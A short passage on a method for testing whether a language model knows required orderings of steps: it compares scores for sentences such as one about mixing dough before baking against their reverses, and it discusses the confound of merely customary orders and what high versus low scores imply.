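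One weakness is that a merely customary order, such as salt before pepper, would also produce a large d. The researcher could reduce this problem by using sentences that state a requirement, such as "You cannot bake the dough until you have mixed it", and comparing each with its reverse. A high score would be strong evidence that the model already had the knowledge, but a low score would be inconclusive because the model might store the knowledge in a form that this test doesn't detect.
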